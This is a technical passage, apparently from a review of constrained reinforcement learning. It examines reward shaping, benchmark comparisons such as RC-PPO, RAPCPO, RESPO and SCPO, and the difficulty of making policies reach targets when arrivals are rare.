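Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and propose a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function of the state that might measure distance, and adds

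γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Over N steps, the discounted additions sum to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the rollout never ends and Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s_0) remains. The policy cannot influence that term, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Without discounting, the additions around a loop sum to zero, as *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) points out, so riding in circles earns nothing extra.

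Most work on shaping concerns rewards. Berducci and Grosu, for example, shape the reward of a CMDP with a potential for target and comfort requirements, and use the constraints for safety. Costs can be shaped the same way. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds cost when the agent moves closer to violating a constraint and subtracts it when the agent backs away. To help the agent reach a target, the designer would reverse this and subtract cost when the agent gets closer.

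Shaping leaves a cost constraint unchanged under three conditions. The shaping must use the same γ as the constraint. The designer must lower the limit from d to d − E[Φ(s_0)], because shaping changes every policy's expected cost by −E[Φ(s_0)]. In episodes that end after N steps, the potential Φ must be zero in the final state, even when the episode ends because time runs out. Without this last condition, a potential equal to the distance to the target would add a cost to each failed rollout based on how far from the target it ended, and the constraint would no longer depend only on the probability of arrival.

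In the ten-decision example, a suitable potential gives a refund of 0.1 for each advance in an unbroken run and takes the refunds back at the first hold. A rollout with four advances and then a hold gets a refund of 0.4 and then loses it, so its total is still 0. A successful rollout still has a total of −1.

But shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected cost, so it also leaves the gradient of that cost unchanged. The slope at θ = 0.5 is still 0.02, and the linearised constraint still requires an increase of 46. If CPO estimates the gradient from the total cost of each rollout, the estimate is still zero when no rollout in the batch reaches the target.

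Shaping helps only if the estimate covers a few steps and relies on the critic for the rest. Before the critic has learned anything, each advance appears to save 0.1 and a hold appears to lose the refunds so far, which is enough to push θ upwards even if no rollout reaches the target. Once the critic has learned that nearly every rollout ends up losing its refunds, it predicts that loss and the signal disappears, so the policy has to start reaching the target before then.

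*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* finds a related limit on reward shaping. It measures a problem's difficulty by the largest expected reward that an agent must give up to get from one state to another. Under mild conditions, shaping the reward with a potential changes this quantity by at most a factor of two.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that studies reporting faster learning with potentials mostly used grid worlds or other small problems, and that most successes in robotics relied on direct shaping, which doesn't preserve the best policy. Direct shaping can give the policy a lasting signal because it changes the problem, so the designer has to check separately that the trained policy reaches the target.

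### Producing more arrivals

Other remedies change which experiences the policy learns from. Hindsight replay, a method from 2017, gives the policy its goal as an input and relabels failed rollouts as successes at whatever they did achieve. In the ten-decision example, a rollout that advances four times and then holds becomes a success for the goal "advance four times". At θ = 0.5, about 50 rollouts in a batch of 100 reach at least the first position, and about three reach at least the fifth. If the policy learns from these to make the first five advances reliably, but still has a probability of 0.5 of making each of the other five, it reaches the target in one rollout in 32. Only about 4 per cent of batches then contain no rollout that reaches the target.

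Relabelling is awkward to combine with CPO because CPO estimates costs from rollouts of the current policy, while a relabelled rollout comes from a policy that was pursuing a different goal. Relabelling also selects goals that the policy happened to reach, so its success rate in the relabelled data is too high. A designer who requires arrival with probability 0.9 would still have to measure the probability of arrival on rollouts with the original goal.

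A curriculum starts with easier versions of the task. If training begins with five of the ten advances already made, the policy again reaches the target in one rollout in 32, and the designer can move the start back as the policy improves. This requires a simulator or laboratory in which the designer can place the robot near its target. It also assumes that what the policy learns near the target is useful farther away, which is true in the example because θ is the same at every decision.

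*Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) aids exploration by requiring the policy to take shortest paths. This rules out many wandering rollouts while provably keeping the best policy of the original problem. Unlike an arrival constraint, this constraint can guide a policy that has never reached the target, because a detour between two non-target states already violates it.

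These methods address the right problem because they give the policy successes to learn from, but most of the evidence for them comes from tasks that reward the agent for reaching the target. According to So and colleagues, research on reaching goals has concentrated on rare rewards, largely ignores how the agent gets to the goal, and is difficult to extend to minimising a cost along the way.

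## What do the control benchmarks show?

In the main benchmark, both constrained and unconstrained methods rarely reached the target when only arrival earned reward. When getting closer also earned reward, most of them reached it but used far more energy than methods designed for reaching. These results provide little evidence about CPO, because the two papers that report reach rates for constrained methods did not test it. Both papers also rewarded arrival and limited the cost, so neither tested arrival as a constraint.

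### Six tasks

So and colleagues made the first systematic comparison when they introduced RC-PPO. Their method trains one policy for a range of cost limits, then looks for the lowest limit at which the policy still reaches the target. They tested it on six simulated tasks.

In Pendulum, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright. In PointGoal, a Safety Gym task, a point robot has to drive past hazards to a goal. In Safety Hopper, a one-legged robot has to duck under an obstacle and then raise its head to a target point about twice as far from the start. In Safety HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner has to lift its feet over a low obstacle on the way to its target. In FixedWing, a simulated F-16 has to reach a strip to the east. In WindField, a quadrotor has to reach the centre of a windy city without hitting buildings.

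In most of these tasks, the cost is the squared control input, which represents energy. Pendulum has no unsafe region, so a rollout succeeds whenever the pendulum gets upright. In PointGoal, the robot may start inside a hazard, and the rollout then counts as a failure whatever the robot does next, so even a perfect policy would have a reach rate below 100 per cent.

### The methods in the comparison

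To include CMDP methods, So and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the policy maximises a discounted reward for reaching the target while keeping its discounted energy use within a budget and its discounted penalty for unsafe states at or below zero. The safety constraint therefore has the usual problems of a zero cost limit.

One constrained method was the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, which the paper calls CPPO. For CPPO, So and colleagues tried three budgets: the average cost of RC-PPO's own policy, a third of that cost and a tenth of it. The other constrained method, RESPO, estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state and gives safety more weight where that probability is high. RESPO did best with the middle budget, so they report only that version.

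They also ran PPO and another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with a fixed weight of 0.1 or 10 on cost. The last method, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), learns to reach goals and ignores cost.

### When only arrival earns reward

In the sparse-reward experiments, the methods compared with RC-PPO received a reward of 20 for reaching the target and nothing for getting closer, except in PointGoal, which kept Safety Gym's original reward and so also rewarded progress. Their reach rates were very low in every environment and generally fell as they put more weight on cost. RC-PPO had the highest reach rate on all six tasks.

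This comparison favoured RC-PPO because its training signal was not sparse. RC-PPO learns from a function g that is negative inside the target and usually grows with distance from it. On Pendulum, g is 100 times the squared angle from upright, or −300 inside the target. RC-PPO's signal therefore measures how close a failed rollout came to the target, while the other methods' signals show only that it failed.

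Cost constraints alone can't have caused the low reach rates either, since PPO and SAC had no constraint and CRL ignored cost. One would expect low rates if rare arrivals were the main obstacle, whether arrival is in the reward or in a constraint.

### When getting closer also earns reward

So and colleagues then retrained the other methods with potential-based shaping, using a potential based on distance. Most of them now reached the target on Pendulum, the task for which the paper gives exact figures. The table also includes a test in which So and colleagues added a large amount of random noise to the trained policies' actions:

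| Method | Reach rate | Additional cost | Reach rate with noise | Additional cost with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 1.00 | 35.3 | 1.00 | 132.9 |
| RESPO, middle budget | 1.00 | 92.0 | 1.00 | 179.2 |
| PPO, cost weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 97.7 | 1.00 | 150.2 |
| SAC, cost weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 156.3 | 1.00 | 270.5 |
| PID Lagrangian, largest budget | 1.00 | 212.7 | 0.99 | 298.4 |
| PID Lagrangian, middle budget | 1.00 | 223.2 | 1.00 | 209.0 |
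| CRL | 1.00 | 228.3 | 1.00 | 261.1 |
| PID Lagrangian, smallest budget | 0.67 | not listed | 0.65 | not listed |
| PPO, cost weight 10 | 0.31 | not listed | 0.34 | not listed |
| SAC, cost weight 10 | 0.21 | not listed | 0.20 | not listed |

The paper lists costs only for methods with a reach rate near 100 per cent, which makes sense because a policy that does nothing to reach the target can have a very low cost. RC-PPO's additional cost was 62 per cent below that of RESPO, which had the next lowest. RC-PPO saved energy by swinging the pendulum back and forth for longer, building up momentum with small pushes.

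On the other tasks, So and colleagues also report that RC-PPO had a similar reach rate to the best alternative and a lower cost. In WindField, the cost includes a constant amount for staying in the air, so RC-PPO saved energy by arriving sooner. The quadrotor first flew downwind, carried by the wind.

Noise reduced RC-PPO's advantage. With large noise on Pendulum, its additional cost nearly quadrupled, and its lead over PPO with the low cost weight shrank from 64 per cent to 12 per cent. The smaller advantage is unsurprising because So and colleagues derived RC-PPO for environments without randomness.

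### How much of the failure was built in?

Three of the methods in the table often failed to reach the target, but their settings gave little incentive to reach it. PPO and SAC with a cost weight of 10 lose 10 points for each unit of energy. If they earn the 20 points for arrival only once, arriving increases their total reward only when the trip uses less than 2 units. RC-PPO needed about 35 additional units on average, so for most starts the best policy under these settings is to stay away from the target. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. With a cost weight of 0.1, the arrival reward offsets 200 units of energy, and both algorithms always reached the target.

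The smallest budget of the PID Lagrangian method has a similar flaw. If RC-PPO's cost is close to the minimum and all starts require about the same cost, a policy limited to a tenth of that cost could reach the target in only about a tenth of rollouts. The middle budget would allow arrival in a third of rollouts. Similarly, the limit of 5 units in the ten-decision example allows arrival in at most half of rollouts.

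The PID Lagrangian policies did much better, reaching the target in 67 per cent of rollouts with the smallest budget and in all of them with the middle one. One possible reason is that the budgets were looser than they look. The constraint applies to the discounted cost, whereas the evaluation adds up the cost without discounting. At γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs a cost of one per step for 200 steps has a total cost of 200 but a discounted cost of only 87. If So and colleagues set the budgets from undiscounted costs, as their description suggests, a policy could incur considerably more cost than RC-PPO and still satisfy the constraint.

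Another possibility is that the PID controller did not enforce the budget. Its additional cost was about six times RC-PPO's even with the largest budget, which was meant to match RC-PPO's cost. Discounting alone would explain a factor of six only if the policy ran for hundreds of steps or used most of its energy very late. The only controller gains that So and colleagues list are 1 for K_P and K_D and 0.0001 for K_I. With such a small K_I, the multiplier may have risen too slowly to bring the policy back within its budget.

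RESPO's result also suggests that the multiplier mattered a great deal. With the same middle budget as the PID Lagrangian method, its additional cost was 92 units instead of 223. Pendulum has no unsafe region, so the probability of entering one is zero and RESPO's objective becomes the ordinary Lagrangian. Reachability analysis therefore can't explain RESPO's lower costs on Pendulum, although So and colleagues credit it for them. The two methods differ there mainly in how they set the multiplier, so much of the gap between RC-PPO and the PID Lagrangian method could come from tuning.

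### The search over reward weights

So and colleagues anticipated this objection and asked whether CMDP methods would do well with the right parameters. To find out, they trained PPO with the reward

r = R·(1 if in the target) − P·(1 if not in the target) − β·c,

where c is the cost of the step. They tried five values of R between 2 and 20,000, five settings of P between 1 and 10,000, and β at 0.1, 1 and 10, or 75 combinations in all. Some policies reached the target more often and others spent less. But RC-PPO beat the whole Pareto front, which consists of the policies that no other policy in the search could match on both reach rate and cost. So and colleagues conclude that RC-PPO does better because it solves a better-formulated problem, and not because they chose poor settings for the other methods.

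The search is good evidence that no simple reweighting of PPO's reward would have closed the gap. It is weaker evidence about constrained methods, because none of the 75 runs had a budget or an adjustable multiplier. A search over budgets and controller gains would have tested the PID Lagrangian method more directly.

All 75 combinations also reward speed, which is not part of the original aim. Each subtracts at least one point for every step outside the target, and discounting further favours early arrival. If arrival is worth 200 units of energy, as with R at 20 and β at 0.1, a delay of one step at γ = 0.99 loses up to 2 units. PPO is therefore rewarded for pushing harder and arriving sooner, while RC-PPO's solution to Pendulum used little energy because it was slower. Some of PPO's extra energy use may come from this reward for speed and not from combining the aims in one score. A search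 that included P = 0 and values of γ closer to 1 could separate the two explanations.

### The follow-up with noisy actions

In 2026, Pan and colleagues repeated five of the six tasks with their own method, RAPCPO. It estimates the probability of safe arrival from each state and minimises cost only where that estimate is high enough. They left PointGoal, FixedWing and Pendulum deterministic, and added 10 per cent Gaussian noise to the actions in Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah. They used distance-based reward shaping for all the baselines that needed a reward for arrival.

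With the same amount of training, RAPCPO reached the target 78 per cent of the time on PointGoal and 89 per cent on FixedWing, compared with 62 and 74 per cent for RC-PPO. RC-PPO was unstable on the two noisy tasks, so Pan and colleagues gave it twice as many training iterations in their main comparison. On Pendulum, the two methods had similar reach rates and costs.

The paper shows the reach rates of the other methods only in charts, but one can estimate them from its cost table. This lists the average cost of safe rollouts, which it describes as successful, of unsafe, unsuccessful rollouts and of all rollouts together. If a share f of the rollouts succeeded, the overall average is f times the first figure plus (1 − f) times the second, so

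f = (unsafe cost − overall cost) / (unsafe cost − safe cost).

For RESPO on PointGoal, this gives (165.07 − 132.57)/(165.07 − 124.51), or about 80 per cent. The full results, with the estimated share of successful rollouts first and the average cost of all rollouts second, are:

| Method | PointGoal | FixedWing | Safety Hopper | Safety HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 79% / 61.5 | 89% / 36.8 | 91% / 43.2 | 78% / 42.7 |
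| RC-PPO | 76% / 108.3 | 87% / 56.7 | 92% / 65.2 | 77% / 71.5 |
| RESPO | 80% / 132.6 | 92% / 77.8 | 95% / 73.4 | 84% / 82.3 |
| PPO, fixed cost weight | 72% / 236.2 | 82% / 202.6 | 85% / 106.5 | 75% / 121.9 |
| CVaR method | 45% / 97.4 | 45% / 51.4 | 52% / 68.8 | 37% / 57.2 |
| Sauté | 39% / 73.6 | 36% / 44.2 | 43% / 56.9 | 35% / 51.4 |

The estimates for RAPCPO are within four percentage points of the reach rates that Pan and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper, so the method of calculation seems sound. But if the table counts rollouts that stay safe without reaching the target as safe, the method would overestimate the success of a policy that often produces them. Pan and colleagues describe the reach rates of Sauté and the CVaR method as extremely low, which fits the estimates only if something like this inflated them.

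RAPCPO's clearest advantage is its lower rollout cost, which is 41 to 54 per cent below RESPO's and 34 to 43 per cent below RC-PPO's. The estimates don't show a similar advantage in reaching the target. In them, RESPO, a constrained method, has a slightly higher success rate on all four tasks, whereas Pan and colleagues report that RAPCPO had the higher reach rates on the two noisy ones. The differences are small enough that they could depend on which runs the table includes.

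None of the three best methods gets much above 80 per cent on PointGoal. If Pan and colleagues kept the original set-up, in which some episodes start inside hazards, no policy could have reached 100 per cent.

### Why the strict methods seldom arrived

Sauté and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) method did worst because they limit cost more strictly than an ordinary CMDP, which limits the average cost over all rollouts. Sauté aims to keep every rollout within the budget. The CVaR method limits the average cost of the worst rollouts, such as the worst tenth.

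Pan and colleagues explain that such strictness works well for avoiding danger because only a few states incur the cost, and a good policy can stay out of them. Energy use incurs a cost in nearly every state, including those on the way to the target, so a method that is strict about preventing high costs becomes too conservative to reach it.

The ten-decision example shows how large this effect can be. Arrival takes 10 units of energy, and the limit is 5:

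| What must stay within 5 units | Highest possible probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| The average over all rollouts | 1/2 |
| The average over the worst tenth of rollouts | 1/20 |
| Every rollout | 0 |

In the middle row, one rollout in twenty can reach the target because half of the worst tenth of rollouts then cost 10 units each and the other half can cost nothing.

Pan and colleagues made this problem more likely by setting the budget to RAPCPO's average cost, so that all methods would have a comparable allowance. Many of RAPCPO's own rollouts presumably had costs above that average. A method that must keep every rollout within the budget therefore has a harder task than RAPCPO did, even if discounting loosens the limit somewhat. The strict methods' low reach rates are partly a result of this choice of budget, as were the low rates at the smallest budget in the earlier study.

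Pan and colleagues add that these methods often keep costs low by staying in safe regions without completing the task. This seems to explain only some of the failures in their results. On PointGoal, the cost is three times the squared action, so a robot that stood still would incur none. Sauté's unsuccessful rollouts had an average cost of 82, compared with 61 for its successful ones, so many of these robots must have kept moving without reaching the goal.

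An experiment with RAPCPO gives a clearer example of a policy that keeps its safety cost low by barely moving. The main experiments used an arrival threshold p of 0.5. When Pan and colleagues set it to 0 on Safety Hopper, the robot hardly moved, and both its cost and its reach rate were very low. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high reach rates at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose steeply while the reach rate barely improved, which they attribute to noise in the actions.

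### Changing only the learning signal

Another of Pan and colleagues' experiments comes closest to isolating the effect of rare arrivals. They trained two versions of RAPCPO for the same number of iterations. One version learned the probability of arrival from a signal that appears only when a rollout reaches the target. The other used a function that also varies with the state outside the target, much like the distance function in RC-PPO. The reach rates were:

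| Learning signal | PointGoal | FixedWing | Safety Hopper | Safety HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the target | 45% | 47% | 32% | 44% |
| Also on the way | 78% | 88% | 94% | 80% |

Both versions have the same target and threshold, so a difference in the goal is unlikely to explain the gap. The version with the sparser signal had less to learn from and did far worse, as expected from the calculations with empty batches. Its reach rates of 32 to 47 per cent show that policies can still learn from a sparse signal. On these tasks, they must have reached the target often enough during training to learn something from it.

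Pan and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of discounting on the baselines by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, the value RAPCPO uses, but the baselines performed significantly worse. A higher γ distorts the aim less, but it also makes each estimate depend on more distant and less predictable steps, and it evidently made learning harder in these experiments.

### The missing tests of CPO

The two benchmark papers use the name CPPO for different methods. In So and colleagues' paper, it refers to the PID Lagrangian method, whose policy usually reached the target but accumulated too much cost. In Pan and colleagues' paper, it refers to the CVaR method, whose policy often failed to reach the target. Neither method is CPO, since neither takes CPO's recovery steps or solves its constrained problem in each update. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute the calculations about how CPO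 behaves when the policy rarely reaches the target.

Wang and Zhu's formal verification paper, *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (2023), lists CPO among the methods that keep total safety violations under a threshold, and states that "aggregate safety costs do not support reachability constraints". This is too strong as a claim about what a cumulative cost can express, because an undiscounted cost of −1 on first arrival can encode reaching the target. It may be right about what CPO can learn in practice, but Wang and Zhu did not run CPO or any other constrained method.

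Wang and Zhu instead tested whether they could train controllers and prove that every rollout from a small set of starting states is safe and ends in the target. The controllers were short programs with rules such as "if this sum is positive, use this formula". Wang and Zhu obtained a controller with such a proof on all 14 benchmarks. They compared their tool with others only on the time needed to verify a controller, and they note that they did not intend this as a contest.

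However, they trained the first version of each controller with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a shaped reward for actions that lead towards the target and a penalty for those that lead to danger. Seven of the 14 controllers passed verification without further changes. The other seven already performed well in tests, and mainly needed adjusting because the verifier overestimates the set of states a controller might enter. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train controllers to reach a target reliably on small problems when the reward gives enough guidance. But two of the 14 benchmarks had no target, and the starting states were often very close together. In one task, the two starting coordinates varied by only 0.02 each.

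*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*, a workshop paper on a very similar system, reports that its experiments show the benefits of verifier feedback. Its abstract doesn't mention a comparison with CPO either.

Safety Gym provides the closest thing to evidence about CPO itself, since the return there depends largely on reaching goals. CPO kept most of PPO's return, so it must have reached goals fairly often, though it usually exceeded its cost limit. Those experiments rewarded progress as well as arrival, so they don't show what CPO does when arrivals are its only feedback.

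A direct test would be fairly simple. CPO would receive an undiscounted cost of −1 for the first arrival in each rollout, provided it came before a deadline. Training would start from policies that reach the target in, say, one rollout in ten, a hundred or ten thousand, and the test would record how many rollouts CPO needs to meet the constraint. Running TRPO with a reward of +1 in place of the −1 cost would show how much of any failure comes from CPO's handling of constraints and how much from the rarity of arrivals.

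## Does constraining every state instead of the sum solve the problem?

Constraining every state can make a policy safer, because the policy can no longer offset a dangerous moment with many safe ones. It doesn't make the policy reach its target, though. A robot that never moves can also be safe in every state, so these methods usually rely on the reward to bring the robot to its target.

### The worst state on a rollout

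In symbols, the safety value that Yu and colleagues constrain is

V(s) = max_t h(s_t),

where h is positive in unsafe states. For a quadrotor that must stay between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5, they set h to the larger of 0.5 − z and z − 1.5, where z is the altitude. At z = 1, h is −0.5, and at z = 1.7 it is 0.2.

The worst state is either the current one or one that comes later, so

V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)},

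where s′ is the next state. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one. The Bellman equation for a cumulative cost adds the two terms, while this one keeps only the larger.

Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 3 metres per step and can reduce its speed by 1 before it moves in each step. Let h be the car's position in metres relative to the line, negative before the line and positive past it. If the car starts braking 2 metres before the line, it moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops 1 metre past the line. The values of h along the way are −2, 0 and 1, so the safety value is already 1 when the car is still 2 metres short of the line. If it starts braking 3 metres before the line, it stops exactly at the line, and the safety value is 0.

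The feasible set contains every state from which some policy can keep h at or below zero for ever. At a speed of 3, the set begins 3 metres from the line. Control engineers have traditionally computed such sets on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of this approach at six variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning instead and handled up to 18.

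### Discounting a maximum

The equation needs a change before a program can learn from it. For a car parked 1 metre before the line, it reads V = max{−1, V}, which holds for any V of −1 or more. If a neural network starts with an estimate of 5, training will never correct it. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}.

For the parked car, the only solution is now −1. More generally, applying the equation to any two estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value as γ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this approach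 that assumes the worst possible disturbance.

Discounting makes distant danger look smaller, just as it does with distant arrivals. If a car will spend k steps with h at −2 and then stay a metre over the line forever, its discounted value is 3γ^k − 2. At γ = 0.99, this is negative whenever k is above 40, so the car appears safe even though it is certain to cross the line.

### A constraint for every start

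A policy that only minimises the safety value takes the safest action everywhere, even when it is far from violating the constraint. Yu and colleagues wanted the policy to earn reward too, so their method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), maximises the expected return subject to V(s) ≤ 0 for every start state in the feasible set. A low safety value at one start state therefore can't offset a positive value at another, as it could if the constraint applied only to the average.

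With so many constraints, a single multiplier is not enough. RCRL trains a second neural network that gives each state its own multiplier λ(s). Writing R(s) for the expected return from s, the policy minimises the average of

−R(s) + λ(s)V(s),

while λ(s) rises wherever V(s) is positive.

If a start state lies outside the feasible set, V(s) stays positive under any policy, and λ(s) climbs until it reaches a cap set by the designer. The reward then hardly matters for that state, and training mainly reduces the worst violation. A car 2 metres from the stop line would brake as hard as possible and cross by 1 metre instead of 3 or 4. This is useful because nobody knows the feasible set in advance, and the multipliers gradually show which states lie outside it.

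Yu and colleagues prove that RCRL converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems. The safety guarantee applies only after training, and they report that RCRL causes more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

In the main control test, the quadrotor had to follow a circle that went beyond its altitude limits. RCRL followed the circle closely within the limits and learned to avoid violations entirely. A Lagrangian method and a fixed-penalty method earned more reward but broke the limits. Another method used a control barrier function, which restricts how fast h may rise as it approaches zero. It also committed no violations, but its quadrotor flew horizontally and followed the circle badly.

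### Getting back to safety

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that RCRL may leave a policy stuck outside the feasible set. Suppose a robot has strayed into a restricted area where each step is a violation of size 1. To get out, it must take 20 steps through a worse area, where each step is a violation of size 3, after which it can stay safe forever. The largest violation is 1 if the robot stays and 3 if it leaves, so a policy that minimises the largest violation keeps the robot in the restricted area forever.

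The maximum also gives the policy little to learn from. If a change removes ten violations but leaves the largest one, the safety value at states before it does not change.

Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, goes back to a discounted sum of costs and adds an estimate p(s) of the probability that the rollout will enter the unsafe set. It learns this estimate from the rule

p(s) = max{1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, γp(s′)}.

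If a rollout becomes unsafe after T steps, this gives γ^T, so p understates the probability of distant violations.

RESPO uses p to divide its objective into two parts. With C(s) for the expected discounted cost, it maximises

(1 − p)R(s) − pC(s),

and also imposes the constraint C(s) = 0 with weight 1 − p. Where p is near 0, the policy earns reward without committing violations. Where p is near 1, it ignores the reward and reduces the total cost. Unlike RCRL, the method also works when the environment or the policy is random.

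The estimate p has to describe the safest available policy, because otherwise RESPO would treat some states as impossible to protect when a better policy could keep them safe. Ganai and colleagues therefore update p more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. When they updated p too quickly, it reflected the current policy's mistakes, and updating it too slowly gave the multiplier time to grow very large. Both changes led to overcautious policies that earned little reward.

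RESPO has a guarantee of return. In a deterministic environment with no time limit, if some policy can get from a state to the feasible set, then the best policy under RESPO's objective also gets there, provided that γ is close enough to 1. In the example with the restricted area, the discounted costs are:

| Behaviour | Largest violation | Total cost at γ = 0.95 | Total cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
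| Stays in the restricted area | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Leaves through the worse area | 3 | 38 | 55 |

Leaving has a lower discounted cost only if γ is above about 0.98. Ganai and colleagues don't say how close γ has to be to 1 in general, and the threshold depends on how long and how costly the way back is.

This result shows that the best policy reaches a target, which here is the feasible set, the places where the robot can stay safe. It does so because the robot is penalised at every step until it returns to that set, but training may not find the best policy. The result also does not cover a target chosen for other reasons, such as the loading dock, because the robot can return to any place in the feasible set and may never visit the dock.

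In Ganai and colleagues' experiments, RESPO generally earned the most reward of the safe methods while keeping violations low. On a Safety Gym task in which a point robot presses buttons, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. They also ran PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero, which produced few violations and almost no reward. RESPO also requires zero cost, but it gives less weight to states where violations are likely to be unavoidable, so violations there raise the multiplier less. RESPO reached the target at high rates on the control benchmarks, where it was rewarded for getting closer to the target.

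### Turning a maximum back into a sum

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) brings the worst state back into the form that CPO can handle. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add to the state a number M, the largest cost so far on the rollout. At each step, the policy pays only the amount by which the new cost exceeds M:

D = max{c − M, 0}.

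If the costs on a rollout are 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, counting only the amount by which each cost exceeds the highest earlier one gives 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. These add up to 5, the largest cost. Chow and colleagues do the same for costs of 0 and 1 by using a bit to count only the first visit to a hazard.

SCPO then limits the expected undiscounted sum of these cost increments. Its updates resemble CPO's, with a trust region, a line search and a recovery step. Unlike CPO, SCPO adds the worst-case prediction error to the predicted cost. This error depends on the number of steps in an episode instead of the discount factor.

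The cost increments are harder to learn from than ordinary costs. Once the worst moment of a rollout has passed, every later increment is zero, so most of the values the critic has to learn are also zero. Zhao and colleagues discard enough of these zeros to leave equal numbers of zero and nonzero values. In an ablation with a drone, SCPO without this step earned less reward and did not get its costs close to zero.

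Despite its name, SCPO still limits an average over rollouts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation. When the cost is 1 in unsafe steps and 0 in all others, the average largest cost is simply the share of rollouts with any unsafe step. For three policies that Safety Gym's limit of 25 treats as equally safe, it gives very different results:

| Policy | Average total cost | Average largest cost |
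|---|---|---|
| Every rollout has 25 unsafe steps | 25 | 1 |
| One rollout in ten has 250 unsafe steps | 25 | 0.1 |
| One rollout in 40 is unsafe at all 1,000 steps | 25 | 0.025 |

A limit of 0.05 on the average largest cost would accept only the last policy, although it has the worst individual rollouts. This is because the average depends on how many rollouts are unsafe, not on how long each one stays unsafe.

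Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on tasks in which robots had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars, with a cost limit of zero for all the constrained methods. SCPO brought the average cost close to zero for several robots, from a simple point robot to a four-legged one, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did not. The humanoid was an exception. SCPO had the lowest cost per step there, but a higher cost per episode than several other methods. The humanoid trained with SCPO took more cautious paths around the hazards, and since an episode ended at the goal, slower trips left more time for costs to accumulate.

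With a limit of zero, constraining the maximum cost is equivalent to constraining the sum, because costs are never negative and either average is zero only if the policy avoids costs entirely. Zhao and colleagues attribute SCPO's success to limiting the maximum instead of the sum, but at this limit the difference must come from how the methods learn. SCPO's allowance for prediction errors may have helped, since it makes the policy keep a margin that CPO's updates lack.

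### Combining the two kinds of signal

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, October 2026) uses both a cost budget and a prediction of danger. Its method, RADPO, trains a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in several steps. To predict danger, RADPO learns the average of γ^T, where T is now the number of steps until the first unsafe one. It uses a γ of 0.9 for this prediction, so a violation that is certain to happen in five steps counts as 0.59, and one that is certain to happen in fifty steps counts as 0.005.

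RADPO multiplies this prediction by a fixed coefficient and an adjustable weight, then subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises when the average cost of recent episodes exceeds a budget of 25 and falls when the average is below it. The subtraction penalises the policy before it enters a hazard, by an amount that depends on the budget. The prediction stops at the first violation, so it cannot by itself represent a budget on the cost of a whole episode.

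Simsir and colleagues compared RADPO with several safe methods, including RESPO but not CPO, on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with six random seeds each. RADPO had a higher average return and a lower average cost than the other methods on the two circular-path tasks. It also had the highest return on the two goal tasks, but other methods did better on two of the six speed-limit tasks. In an ablation on the goal task with a car, replacing the first-hit prediction with an ordinary cost estimate reduced the return and increased the violations.

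Simsir and colleagues describe the prediction as a learning signal, not a safety certificate. A low value can mean that a violation is unlikely or that it is far off. They rely on the reward alone to train the robot to reach the goal, rewarding it for getting closer and for arriving. When they set the coefficient on the prediction too high in the goal task with the point robot, the penalty outweighed the reward and the policy failed to learn.

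### Why arrival is still missing

All these methods address avoidance. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues list RCRL and RESPO under safe reinforcement learning and put Hsu and colleagues' method in a separate category for reach-avoid problems. The distinction matters when the reward fails to teach a robot the way to the dock, because the constraint V(s) ≤ 0 does nothing to make it move.

Replacing h with the distance to the target would not help, because a constraint on the largest distance would require the robot to be at the target from the start. Reaching the target depends on the best state in a rollout, such as the closest approach, not the worst.

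A constraint on every state can require the robot to arrive by a deadline. The designer extends the state with a clock and a record of whether the robot has arrived, then sets h to 1 at step N if it has not. The safety value can be zero or less only if the robot arrives in time. But every rollout that misses the deadline has a safety value of 1, whether it ended beside the dock or never left its start. If the robot never arrives under a policy, all the rollouts have the same value, so the values can't be used to tell which came closer, as with CPO's empty batches.

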